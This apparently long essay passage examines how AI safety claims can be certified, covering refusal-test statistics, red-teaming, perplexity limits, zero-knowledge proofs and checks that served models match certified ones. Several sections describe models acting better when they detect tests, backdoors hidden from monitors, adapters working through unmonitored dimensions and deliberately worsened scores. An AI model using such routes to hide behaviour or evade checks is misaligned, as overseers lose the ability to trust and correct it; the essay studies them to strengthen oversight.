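The error probability of 0.07% applies to a single attempt. A provider that fails can adjust its model slightly, commit again and ask for another test. With the pass mark of 133 failures in 10,000, a model with a true failure rate of 1.75% has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing. If a provider submitted 1,000 such models, each tested on fresh requests, at least one would pass with a probability of roughly 40%. Readers who saw only the successful certificate could not tell how many attempts the provider had made.

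The auditor can compensate for repeated attempts with larger tests. By Hoeffding's formula, the auditor needs about 18,600 requests per attempt instead of 10,000 to keep the total error at 0.07% over 1,000 attempts. The increase per test is modest, but 1,000 tests would take nearly 19 million fresh requests. Limiting the number of attempts requires far fewer requests, as does charging a fee or a deposit like the one in Kang and colleagues' scheme.

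Reusing a secret test reduces the number of questions needed, but every published score reveals something about them. A provider can try many small changes to its model and keep those that raise the score, and the model gradually adapts to a test the provider has never seen. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an example from the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning. By 2024, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that entrants had overfitted to those tasks.

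*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) works out how large a test must be to stay reliable when it is reused on a leaderboard that reveals only the best results so far. If the test measures a fixed number of criteria, its required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 only doubles it. If the number of criteria also grows, even slowly, the required size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, and the same increase can make it ten times as large. This matters for safety tests because they often report a separate rate for each kind of harm.

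The paper also describes simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, with up to 32,768 submissions each. Even with restricted feedback, the attacks made the best scores unreliable and could put the wrong model in first place. These attacks were deliberate, and it is an open question whether ordinary development does similar damage.

An auditor that can keep its questions secret could avoid most of this leakage by announcing only whether the model passed, without revealing the scores of failed attempts. Until the first pass, the provider learns only that every earlier attempt failed, so it could have chosen the same sequence of models in advance. The chance of a false pass then grows no faster than the number of attempts, even if the auditor uses the same questions every time. This approach doesn't work with proof systems like zkLLMPoT that show the questions to the provider.

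A provider may receive the questions, see that its model would fail, and drop out before proving anything. The auditor should count this as a failed attempt. A public log of commitments would let readers see how many attempts the provider made before passing.

Readers who don't trust the auditor also need to know that the draw was random, since an auditor who favors the provider could pick easy questions. The draw should use a random number that neither side controls and that becomes public only after the commitment, such as the result of a national lottery. A hash of the provider's commitment is a weaker source, because the commitment includes a random number that the provider picks. A provider that knows the pool of questions can try different numbers in private until the hash selects a test its model passes.

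## What a passed threshold leaves unmeasured

A pass covers only what the threshold measures, even if the proof is sound and the provider committed to the model before anyone chose the questions. How much that leaves out depends on the kind of claim. The simplest kind is a failure rate, as in the 1% claim.

### When a test finds no failures

The best possible result on a test of harmful requests is no failures at all, and even that is compatible with a small failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the requests are independent random draws, the chance that a model gets through *n* of them without a failure is

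(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*pn*).

If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials drops to about 5% when *pn* reaches ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After *n* clean trials, an auditor can therefore rule out any failure rate above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

With 10,000 clean trials the limit is 0.03%. If users send a model 10 million requests of this kind a day, the test can't rule out 3,000 harmful answers a day, though the real number may well be zero. The last column below extends the earlier estimate for FlashProve on one prover.

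| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 10 million requests | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 1 hour |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 10 hours |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 | 6 weeks |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 3.4 years |

More machines would shorten the proving time, but finding 30 million fresh and realistic harmful requests would be much harder.

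An average failure rate also doesn't show which kinds of harm the failures involve. Suppose a test spreads its requests evenly over 16 kinds of harm. A model could comply with 16% of the requests about biological weapons, refuse everything else, and still meet a 1% limit overall. An auditor can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, but each threshold then needs its own set of requests. Ruling out rates above 0.03% for all 16 kinds takes 160,000 requests.

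### People who look for failures

The rule of three assumes that requests arrive at random. People who want a harmful answer choose their requests, and they can try again.

Suppose a model has a 0.03% chance of complying each time it receives a harmful request, purely because of randomness in how it generates text. Somebody who sends the same request 2,300 times has an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and a simple program can send that many in an afternoon.

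Suppose instead that all the failures come from one odd phrasing, which makes the model comply every time but appears in only one in 100,000 ordinary requests. A random test of 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing it. Someone who finds it by searching will succeed on every attempt and can post it online. More people will then use it, and the failure rate in real use will rise even though the model has not changed.

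In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers search for such weaknesses. They adapt each request to the model's last answer, split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, or use the model's weights to calculate which wording is most likely to work.

One harmful answer shows that an attack works, but an unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. It has no equivalent of the 3/*n* bound, because the attempts are not independent draws from a fixed source. A team that finds nothing in 200 hours may lack an idea that the next team starts with. The auditor can report how many people searched, for how long, and with what skills and access. Readers can use that to compare models, but not to calculate a failure rate.

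A proof that the committed model wrote every answer does not show that the testers were skilled. An auditor can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to the result of a particular attack program with a fixed number of attempts. The provider can prove that result like any other test result. As with test questions, the provider must commit to its model before it sees the program.

### Guarantees for every input in a region

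Some certificates cover every input within a small region rather than a sample of inputs. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves such guarantees for models with hidden weights. In one example, a hospital's model predicts patients' risk levels from the symptoms they report. A typo or a synonym should not change a patient's risk level, but the hospital can't show this by publishing the weights, which may reveal health records.

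The property is called *local robustness*. Take one input *x*₀, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and a small distance ε. The model is locally robust at *x*₀ if

label(*x*) = label(*x*₀) for every *x* in which no number differs from its counterpart in *x*₀ by more than ε.

There are far too many such inputs to test one by one. PANDA builds on CROWN, an established method that encloses each curved step of a neural network between two straight lines. CROWN uses straight lines because the largest value of a straight-line formula over a region is easy to calculate. Layer by layer, it calculates an upper limit on how far a rival label's score could exceed the predicted label's. If the limit is zero or less, no input in the region changes the prediction to that rival.

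Here is a toy case with a single input number *x* between −1 and 3. Suppose the rival's lead is

0.5*x* − max(0, *x*) − 0.6.

Since max(0, *x*) is always at least *x*, the lead is at most −0.5*x* − 0.6. This bound is largest at *x* = −1, where it equals −0.1, so the rival is behind over the whole range.

If the last number were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the rival would still trail everywhere by at least 0.3, but the straight-line limit would be +0.2, so CROWN could not certify the model. Zhong and colleagues therefore call CROWN an *incomplete* verifier. It confirms many true claims but not all, and it cannot reliably show that a claim is false, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence that a model is fragile. A method that always gave the right answer would have to solve an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

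PANDA saves work by having the provider search for good lines outside the proof and prove only that they fit. For an S-shaped activation function, Zhong and colleagues show that checking a line at four points is enough to establish that it fits across the whole interval. These are the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line. The gap between line and curve can only be smallest at one of these four points, whereas checking a scatter of other points would not guarantee that the line fits between them.

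The largest networks Zhong and colleagues tested have 2.9 million weights and recognise handwritten digits. On one processor core, a proof takes about four minutes with the simplest activation function and five and a half with S-shaped ones, and checking it takes 10 to 14 seconds. CROWN alone takes less than half a second. The main earlier system, FairProof, could handle only about 100 weights. But a 13-billion-weight language model is about 4,500 times as large as the networks tested here, and doubling the width of every layer multiplies the work by about eight. The timings are for versions of the proofs that do not fully hide the weights, though Zhong and colleagues expect full zero knowledge to add only a small constant factor.

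PANDA discloses that its proofs cover a whole-number version of the calculation, which introduces rounding, and that it tested but did not prove the assumption linking this version to the original model. Its results differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3% on the digit networks and by 12.6% on a tiny model stored at lower precision. PANDA agreed with CROWN on every claim tested, but the tests used only inputs that CROWN had already certified. This is good evidence that rounding seldom blocks a valid certificate and much weaker evidence that it never lets an invalid one through. A rival system, Azkaban, proves that rounding can't break the guarantee, but its proofs are slower and larger.

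The bigger limitation is that each certificate covers only one starting input, so a provider could try thousands of patients' records and publish certificates only for the ones that passed. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the records after the provider has committed to the model, and publish the share that the provider could certify. A model can also be robust but wrong, for example if it tells a high-risk patient not to worry however the patient spells the symptoms.

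A robustness certificate would not help much with the 1% claim, even if a provider could produce one for a large language model. The certificate would cover only inputs within a small numerical distance of the original, and there is no reason to expect a request to stay within that distance when an attacker rewrites it from scratch or hides it in a story.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is about the easiest property of a language model to prove, because nobody has to grade the model's outputs.

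*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a vast amount of data, so progress in prediction is what to track. To limit the pace of AI development, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people are better able to understand and monitor AI.

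On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

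A cryptographic certificate could do some of the checking, but the provider would have to prove a bad score, and a provider can easily make a model score badly on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

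An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a provider could make a less obvious change by halving the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, gives the more likely one a 90% probability, and is right 90% of the time. Halving the scores lowers that probability to 75%. The model's top choice is unchanged, but its perplexity rises from 1.38 to 1.49, and a proof of the higher figure would be valid.

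Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, four days after Altman and Brockman's post. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit.

Most importantly, perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for the loss and capability score of four OpenAI models. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

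| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss also doesn't reflect the differences in capability among three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

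The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) sets out the other two objections. One is that a lab could change its training, at almost no cost, to worsen the number without making the model worse. The other is that a limit on prediction alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

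The proposed limit applies to the raw model, before reinforcement learning changes its weights, but customers never use that model. To get a certificate, the provider would have to prove both the raw model's score and that the finished product was trained from it. Proofs of training on that scale are still impractical.

Larsen and colleagues, writing two days before Kaplan, had already accepted much of this and still supported a limit. Pachocki had himself listed progress outside this first stage of training among the weaknesses of the idea. Larsen and colleagues argue that this makes a limit incomplete, which is a reason to add other measures rather than reject it. They expect auditors to catch the worst gaming if the auditors can read the training code and data and can train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They admit that what counts as gaming may be unclear,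 for instance when a company changes how it splits text into tokens.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Across 19 models with public weights, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%, so a limit might at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies to the leading private labs, particularly if a limit led them to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

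Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that period came from other sources. The curve has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan's figures seem to me decisive against perplexity as the *only* threshold.

A certificate of compliance would rest on a high loss, which is poor evidence that a model is weak, even though a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable. Kaplan would rather track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much harder to prove than perplexity because they involve long tasks with tools and records of how a company works, so Kaplan wants outside auditors to check them from inside the labs.

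Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has a similar weakness as a threshold. California's Senate Bill No. 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer. Compute is also hard to certify, because a provider can prove that it ran certain calculations but not that it ran no others. A compute threshold is more useful for deciding which companies to examine more closely than for showing that a model is safe.

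### Behaviour that tests may not show

A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it does in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Access to the weights would not always let auditors rule out hidden behaviour, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in certain kinds of model that no feasible inspection of the weights would reveal.

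*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) rules out one class of backdoor by proof instead of trying to detect it. These backdoors are in adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing public model behaves. A company that downloads an adapter may run the model with a monitor that checks its internal activity for signs of trouble, but the monitor reads only part of that activity. In GPT-2, the kind of monitor studied in the paper cannot read 640 of the 768 dimensions. A backdoor that takes its input only from those 640 leaves the monitor's readings unchanged, however strong its effect. Adapters without backdoors use these dimensions too, and none of the statistics that Dahlem and Vieira tried could distinguish them from adapters with backdoors.

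Their solution is to restrict what the adapter can read. Write *x* for the model's internal state at some point and *Mx* for what the monitor reads from it. An adapter adds *BAx* to the model's calculation, where *A* picks out what the adapter reads and *B* determines what it writes. The publisher builds the adapter so that

*A* = *CM*

for some matrix *C*. The adapter then adds *BCMx*, so whatever it reads has to pass through *M* first. If *Mx* = 0, the adapter adds nothing.

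For example, suppose the internal state is three numbers, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and the monitor reads the first two. An adapter that reads 2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ meets the condition, but one that reads 2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + *x*₃ does not, because no combination of the monitor's readings contains *x*₃. In the state (0, 0, 7), the monitor and the first adapter both read zero, while the second adapter reads 7 and can act on it.

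The publisher proves the equation in zero knowledge, keeping *A* and *C* secret. Each proof takes between 6.4 and 48 seconds, and anyone can check it in about a third of a second or less. Proving takes little computation because *M* comes from the public model, leaving only one simple equation to prove. In trials on a model with half a billion weights, adapters built this way kept 98–99% of their usefulness.

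The guarantee holds for every input, including a secret trigger that no tester would think of. This does not contradict the theorem about undetectable backdoors, because that theorem is about telling a clean model from a tampered one, while ServeGuard certifies a relation between the adapter and a public monitor.

A harmful adapter can still work through the dimensions the monitor reads, and someone then has to recognise the harm in the readings. The certificate also doesn't cover anything the original model already did in the dimensions the monitor doesn't read. Dahlem and Vieira state that the choice of monitor is a premise of the proof, not a result. The method also relies on a public base model. A provider whose whole model is secret would need either a further proof that the monitor fits the hidden weights or an auditor with access to them.

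### Several claims, with margins

Defenders of certificates can accept all this and reply that nobody has to rely on a single number. A provider could attach several claims to the same commitment: a failure rate for each kind of harm, the result of a stated adversarial search, and a structural guarantee where one exists.

Making several claims with high joint confidence requires only a modest increase in testing. If five claims each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. Cutting each chance to 1% keeps the total at or below 5%. For a test with no failures in *n* trials, this raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to 4.6/*n*, so it takes about 15,400 clean trials to get the same limit that 10,000 gave before. Combining claims helps less when they share a weakness. For example, five failure rates measured on requests from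 the same source will all miss whatever that source leaves out.

Safety margins account for differences that someone has already measured. In the figures for Claude Fable 5.1, the same weights failed about 11 times as often through the API as on the website. A provider that tested only the website and expected the same ratio would need a failure rate below about 0.09% there to be confident of staying within 1% on both. A provider can't calculate a margin this way for an attack that nobody has found yet, because one new phrasing can raise the success rate for a particular request from almost zero to 100%.

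The rest of the reply is to publish the scope with the result. Readers who understand the subject can then see the gaps, though people who see only a seal will not. For the 1% claim, the scope might state that the test used English requests from a named source, one turn at a time, with no tools and a particular set of standing instructions; that a team of four searched for attacks for 200 hours without access to the weights; and that nobody tested whether further training would undo the refusals. The auditor should write the scope, because a provider has little incentive to mention that last item.

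## Whether the certified model is the one in use

A certificate covers one set of weights under the test conditions. Customers can rely on it only if the provider serves them those weights under similar conditions, and they usually can't tell from the model's answers whether the provider does.

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model, storing the weights in fewer bits, skipping layers or dropping the start of a long conversation. It can also keep the same weights but change the hidden system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), the safety filters, the tools or the reasoning budget, which limits how long the model works on a problem before answering. Later fine-tuning by the provider or a customer changes the weights and can make the model answer requests it used to refuse.

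Some mismatches are accidental, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. In tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. At Anthropic, a bug that went unnoticed for weeks kept the system from choosing the most likely next token, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A certificate for the weights would have stayed valid in both cases.

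### Compressed copies as evidence

For some certificates, the tested model differs from the one in use from the start, because the test ran on an altered copy. Most proof systems use a whole-number version of the model, and the Attestable Audits prototype used a 4-bit version.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured how closely their whole-number model follows the original. The two models agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions. If the disagreements were spread evenly, answers generated by always choosing the most likely token would diverge after six or seven tokens on average. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but the first few words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses.

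Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, compared the probabilities themselves. If a full-precision model gives the possible next tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … and the served version gives them *q*₁, *q*₂, …, the distance between the two is

½ (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …).

The distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. The table shows the share of positions where it exceeded 0.1.

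| Version served | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The usual 16-bit format | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| 8-bit format | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 11% | 28% |

A 500-token answer from the 8-bit Llama would contain eight or nine such positions, while only about one in twelve answers from the 16-bit version would contain any. An 8-bit copy is much closer to the original than a substitute model, but its difference from the original is well beyond ordinary rounding noise. A 4-bit copy is even less precise, and the one in the Attestable Audits prototype scored clearly lower on general knowledge than the full model.

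A weaker copy is especially poor evidence in tests of dangerous abilities, because the full model may manage something the copy could not. For refusals, the error could go either way. An auditor can bound it by running both versions on the same requests. Let *d* be the share of requests on which the copy refuses and the full model complies. Then

failure rate of full model ≤ failure rate of copy + *d*.

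Suppose a test of the copy has ruled out a failure rate above 1.75%. If the auditor then runs 3,000 fresh random requests through both versions and finds no case of this kind, *d* is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the upper limit on the full model's failure rate is 1.85%. The copy's test result is then fair evidence for the 1% claim. If the auditor finds 60 such cases, *d* is around 2%, and the certificate is of little use for the full model.

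Somebody has to run the full model to make this comparison, so the result again depends on trusting an auditor or an enclave, which the proof was meant to make unnecessary. The bound also covers only an average, so an attacker may still find requests on which the versions differ. Serving the certified copy would eliminate the difference, but that copy uses whole-number arithmetic, which Guo and colleagues point out is inefficient on modern GPUs.

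### A public identifier for every answer

Evidence attached to each answer gives a customer the strongest assurance that the certified model produced it. Full proofs like FlashProve's can supply this evidence but require a lot of computation. The serving step of Attestable Audits can also supply it if the customer trusts the enclave. FlashProve-Next, Song's November 2026 proposal for proving answers without a whole-number copy of the model, saves work by checking only a random sample of the computation.

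1. The provider publishes an identifier, called model_id. It is a hash of commitments to the weights as deployed, the hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens and the permitted rounding errors.
2. The provider answers customers with its normal software, which also records intermediate results.
3. When an answer is complete, the provider commits to that record.
4. A hash of the request, the answer and the commitments selects pieces of the computation, with costlier pieces more likely to come up.
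5. The provider proves in zero knowledge that each selected piece follows from its inputs, within the rounding limits.

Anyone with the identifier, the request, the answer and the proof can check the result. If the safety certificate lists the same identifier, the customer knows that the weights and hidden prompts match those that were certified.

Suppose a share σ of the computation is wrong. A single random piece misses the error with probability 1 − σ, and *k* independent pieces all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. The chance of detection is therefore

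1 − (1 − σ)^*k*.

If half of the computation is wrong (σ = 0.5), ten samples have a 99.9% chance of detecting it. Song uses 105 because the provider computes the hash itself and can retry in private with new random numbers. With 105 samples, a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts still has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing.

The scheme takes separate samples from reading the prompt, writing the answer and choosing the tokens. Without this separation, few samples would come from a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt, since the answer is only about 5% of the computation. A provider could then run the certified model on the prompt and write the answer with a model that uses less compute.

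| Threshold σ | Samples per set | Total samples | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

The guarantee applies only when the share of the computation that is wrong reaches σ. At the default σ, a proof can still verify when just under half of the computation is wrong. Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every response.

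The scheme guarantees no more than that, although by the same formula, 105 fairly drawn samples would miss a 10% error only about once in 64,000 draws. But a provider that draws its own samples can repeat the draw until it gets a favourable one. Song reports that this takes 12.5 milliseconds in Lim and Yong's system, which checks far fewer pieces. Both designs can instead use an outside random number that the provider learns only after committing.

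Song chose the default to catch cost-cutting, and it suits that purpose. In tests on a small model, swapping the model or compressing its weights made 68–82% of the pieces of the computation wrong, or 100% when Song also counted pieces that depended on a wrong one.

A safety certificate needs a stricter limit. A provider might be able to turn a refusal into a harmful answer by replacing only the first few words and letting the certified model continue from there. Even σ = 0.1 allows almost 50 replaced tokens in a 500-token answer. Song's guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output.

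Other exclusions also matter for safety. A filter that runs as a separate model needs its own identifier. On very long texts, a provider could take shortcuts whose effects are smaller than the permitted rounding errors. At 32,768 tokens, a cheating provider that knew exactly which parts of the text mattered least could skip 52–55% of the computation, or 33–37% if it also recorded one extra number for each attention step.

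FlashProve-Next is also far from demonstrated on large models. Song has produced complete proofs with the intended number of samples only for a model with 0.6 billion weights. The run on a 4-billion-weight model used only six samples, and Song tested just one component of a 30-billion-weight model. The first version took 65 minutes to prove an answer that took under four seconds to generate. A newer version takes about nine and a half minutes, roughly 103 times as long as generating the answer, but it uses 153 samples with an outside random number and provides a weaker guarantee. In a smaller trial, its verifier rejected all 13 attacks, including the use of 4-bit weights and an altered system prompt.

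Computer-checked proofs cover much of the mathematics, but not its link to the program that builds the proofs. Song has not finished the argument that the newer version keeps the weights secret. To limit the work involved, Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that checks much less of each answer. The provider commits to the output of every neuron in the network. The auditor picks one neuron in the last layer and checks its output against the committed weights and the outputs of the neurons that feed into it. The auditor then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. If the provider ran a different model, the committed outputs won't fit the certified weights.

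For Llama-2-7B, the provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run on the same machine. Each of the provider's proofs is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The auditor holds only a commitment, but every proof reveals some of the weights, so a provider that wants to keep its model secret could not issue many proofs.

There is good evidence that plain substitution of one model for another can be detected. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model. This pair is relevant because a provider might want to serve a version without the safety training. The weights differ by only about 5%, but every path they tested showed a measurable difference. They also tried to forge records by optimisation, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

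A cheat that alters the computation in one place is much harder to catch. In a layer 4,096 neurons wide, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting a single altered neuron, so an auditor would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Security against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models.

IMMACULATE saves computation by requiring proofs for only a few answers. The provider commits to its full-precision model and, for each answer, to the scores from which the served model chose its tokens. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, reveals itself after receiving an answer, and demands a proof of how much those scores differ from the full-precision model's. Logging the scores slows the service by 1% or less.

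A single check often misses compression, but the auditor can repeat it. If the provider cheats on a share ε of requests and each check catches a bad answer with probability *q*, the number of checks needed to keep the chance of missing the provider down to δ is about

ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*).

If a provider compresses the model for 10% of its answers (ε), and a check detects a compressed answer 1% of the time (*q*), an auditor needs about 3,000 checks to keep the chance of missing the change to 5% (δ). Substituting a smaller model is easier to detect. Guo and colleagues measured detection rates of at least 42% for smaller models, and at that rate about 70 checks are enough. They suggest running 3,000 checks a day and allowing up to three alarms, so that an honest provider almost never fails. A provider that compresses 10% of its answers would then have about a one in three chance of failing each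 day, and almost no chance of passing every day for a month.

This reasoning assumes that the provider cheats to save money, and so cheats often. It would be much harder to catch a provider that served an unsafe model only to one customer who made 0.1% of its requests. Even if each check of an answer from the unsafe model had a 42% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 7,100 checks, and no number would be enough if the provider could recognise auditors. That customer would need proofs for the answers it received. The prototype also produces its proofs inside an Intel enclave, so weaknesses in that hardware are weaknesses in the prototype too.

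Statistical fingerprints need no proof. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the fact that a language model picks its words using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. An auditor with the same weights, settings and seed can run the certified model over the provider's answer and should get the same token more than 98% of the time. The auditor then measures how far each mismatched token fell short of the expected one. With 300 tokens, this distinguishes 4-bit models from the certified model almost perfectly.

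In a variant that needs only two tokens, the provider sends compressed summaries of the model's internal activity. These show that the certified model processed the text but not that it generated it, since the provider could have produced the text some other way and run the model over it afterwards.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, need neither the seed nor any cooperation from the provider. They run each answer through the claimed model and calculate

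*z* = Σ(*s*_t − *H*_t) / √(Σσ_t²),

where *s*_t measures how surprising token *t* was to the model, and *H*_t and σ_t² are the average and variance of that surprise when the model writes for itself. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for the batch as a whole. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

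An API-TAIL audit of 200 answers costs less than 16 cents in fees. In the main comparison, two earlier methods caught no substitutions when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. But API-TAIL also misses some substitutions. When one platform mixed in the previous release of the same model, the method caught it in at most 7% of audits with long answers. With short answers, 4-bit versions nearly always passed. In 79–99% of audits, the method flagged a provider that adds its own system prompt, but a flag does not show what changed.

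Results for compression also vary in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which uses the same formula for the number of queries. Every probe detected a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-weight model, but with smaller models, detection depended on the probe.

| Method | What the checker must hold | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Song | The identifier, request, answer and proof | Under one in a trillion misses if at least half of the computation is wrong (default setting) |
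| Anchuri and colleagues | A commitment to the weights | No misses in tests with substitute models; up to 4,095 in 4,096 for one altered neuron |
| Guo and colleagues | A commitment, and requests that look like a customer's | Each check catches 1.3–10.3% of 8-bit answers and 42–99% of answers from a smaller model; estimated false alarms under 1 in 100,000 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The weights, settings and seed | Almost none for 4-bit models after 300 tokens |
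| Mei and colleagues | The weights | With 10% of 200 answers substituted, at least 69% detection in 13 of 16 settings; false alarms up to 6.9% |

The two fingerprinting methods at the bottom of the table work well for open models. For a secret model, only an auditor with access to the weights could use them. That auditor could certify the model and then check each week, with little effort, that the public service still matches it.

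### When a certificate should expire

Any change to the weights, including a small round of fine-tuning, should void a certificate. Changing the number format should also void it, unless a paired comparison shows that the two versions behave alike. Replacing a server or updating its software need not void it if the results stay within the rounding limits.

Changes to the system prompt, tools or reasoning budget can matter as much as new weights, as the gap between Claude Fable 5.1's two failure rates shows. A certificate should lapse when the provider changes any condition that the test relied on, which includes loosening a safety filter if the test included the filters.

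A certificate can also become outdated even if the provider changes nothing, for example when somebody publishes a new way around the model's refusals, finds a flaw in the proof system or steals a chip's signing key. A leak of the test questions doesn't necessarily void the certificate if the provider had committed to the model before the leak.

A public identifier makes part of this check automatic. When the provider changes the weights or the hidden prompt, it has to publish a new identifier, and proofs of new answers no longer match the old certificate. A customer's software could reject answers whose proofs don't match. In Song's design, however, outsiders can't tell a new prompt from a new model, because the provider wants to keep such details secret. The auditor therefore has to treat every new identifier as a new model, unless the provider proves that the weights are unchanged.

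For everything else, Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring for changes in the service's behaviour and configuration, a review after each new release or serious incident, and periodic audits of matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

An auditor shouldn't withdraw a certificate on the first monitoring alarm. At the highest false-alarm rate that Mei and colleagues found for an honest provider, 6.9%, daily audits would produce at least one false alarm in 88% of months. The auditor should instead require the provider to prove by a deadline that the certified model produced the suspicious answers, and suspend the certificate if it can't. The auditor could also sign certificates for only a week at a time, so that they lapse if the provider stops cooperating.

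Certification takes more testing when certificates expire often. A provider that edited its system prompt every week and repeated a 10,000-request test each time would use 520,000 fresh requests a year. It could use far fewer by testing several changes together, but customers would then get fixes to the prompt later.

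## Summary certificates and the people who issue them

An auditor can read a provider's records and question its staff to find out whether the provider hid its worst test results and whether its staff follow the company's safety rules. Cryptography can't show either of these things. The auditor can then publish the conclusion as a summary certificate.

Outsiders cannot repeat the audit, so they have to trust that the auditor was competent enough to recognise a problem, independent enough to report it, and free to look in the right places. They cannot tell from the certificate whether one of these conditions failed.

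### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors offer two standard degrees of confidence, and the wording of the conclusion shows which one the reader is getting.

In a full annual audit, the auditor gives *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor tests the company's controls, compares a sample of transactions with the original documents, and asks outsiders such as banks to confirm balances. The auditor then gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair "in all material respects".

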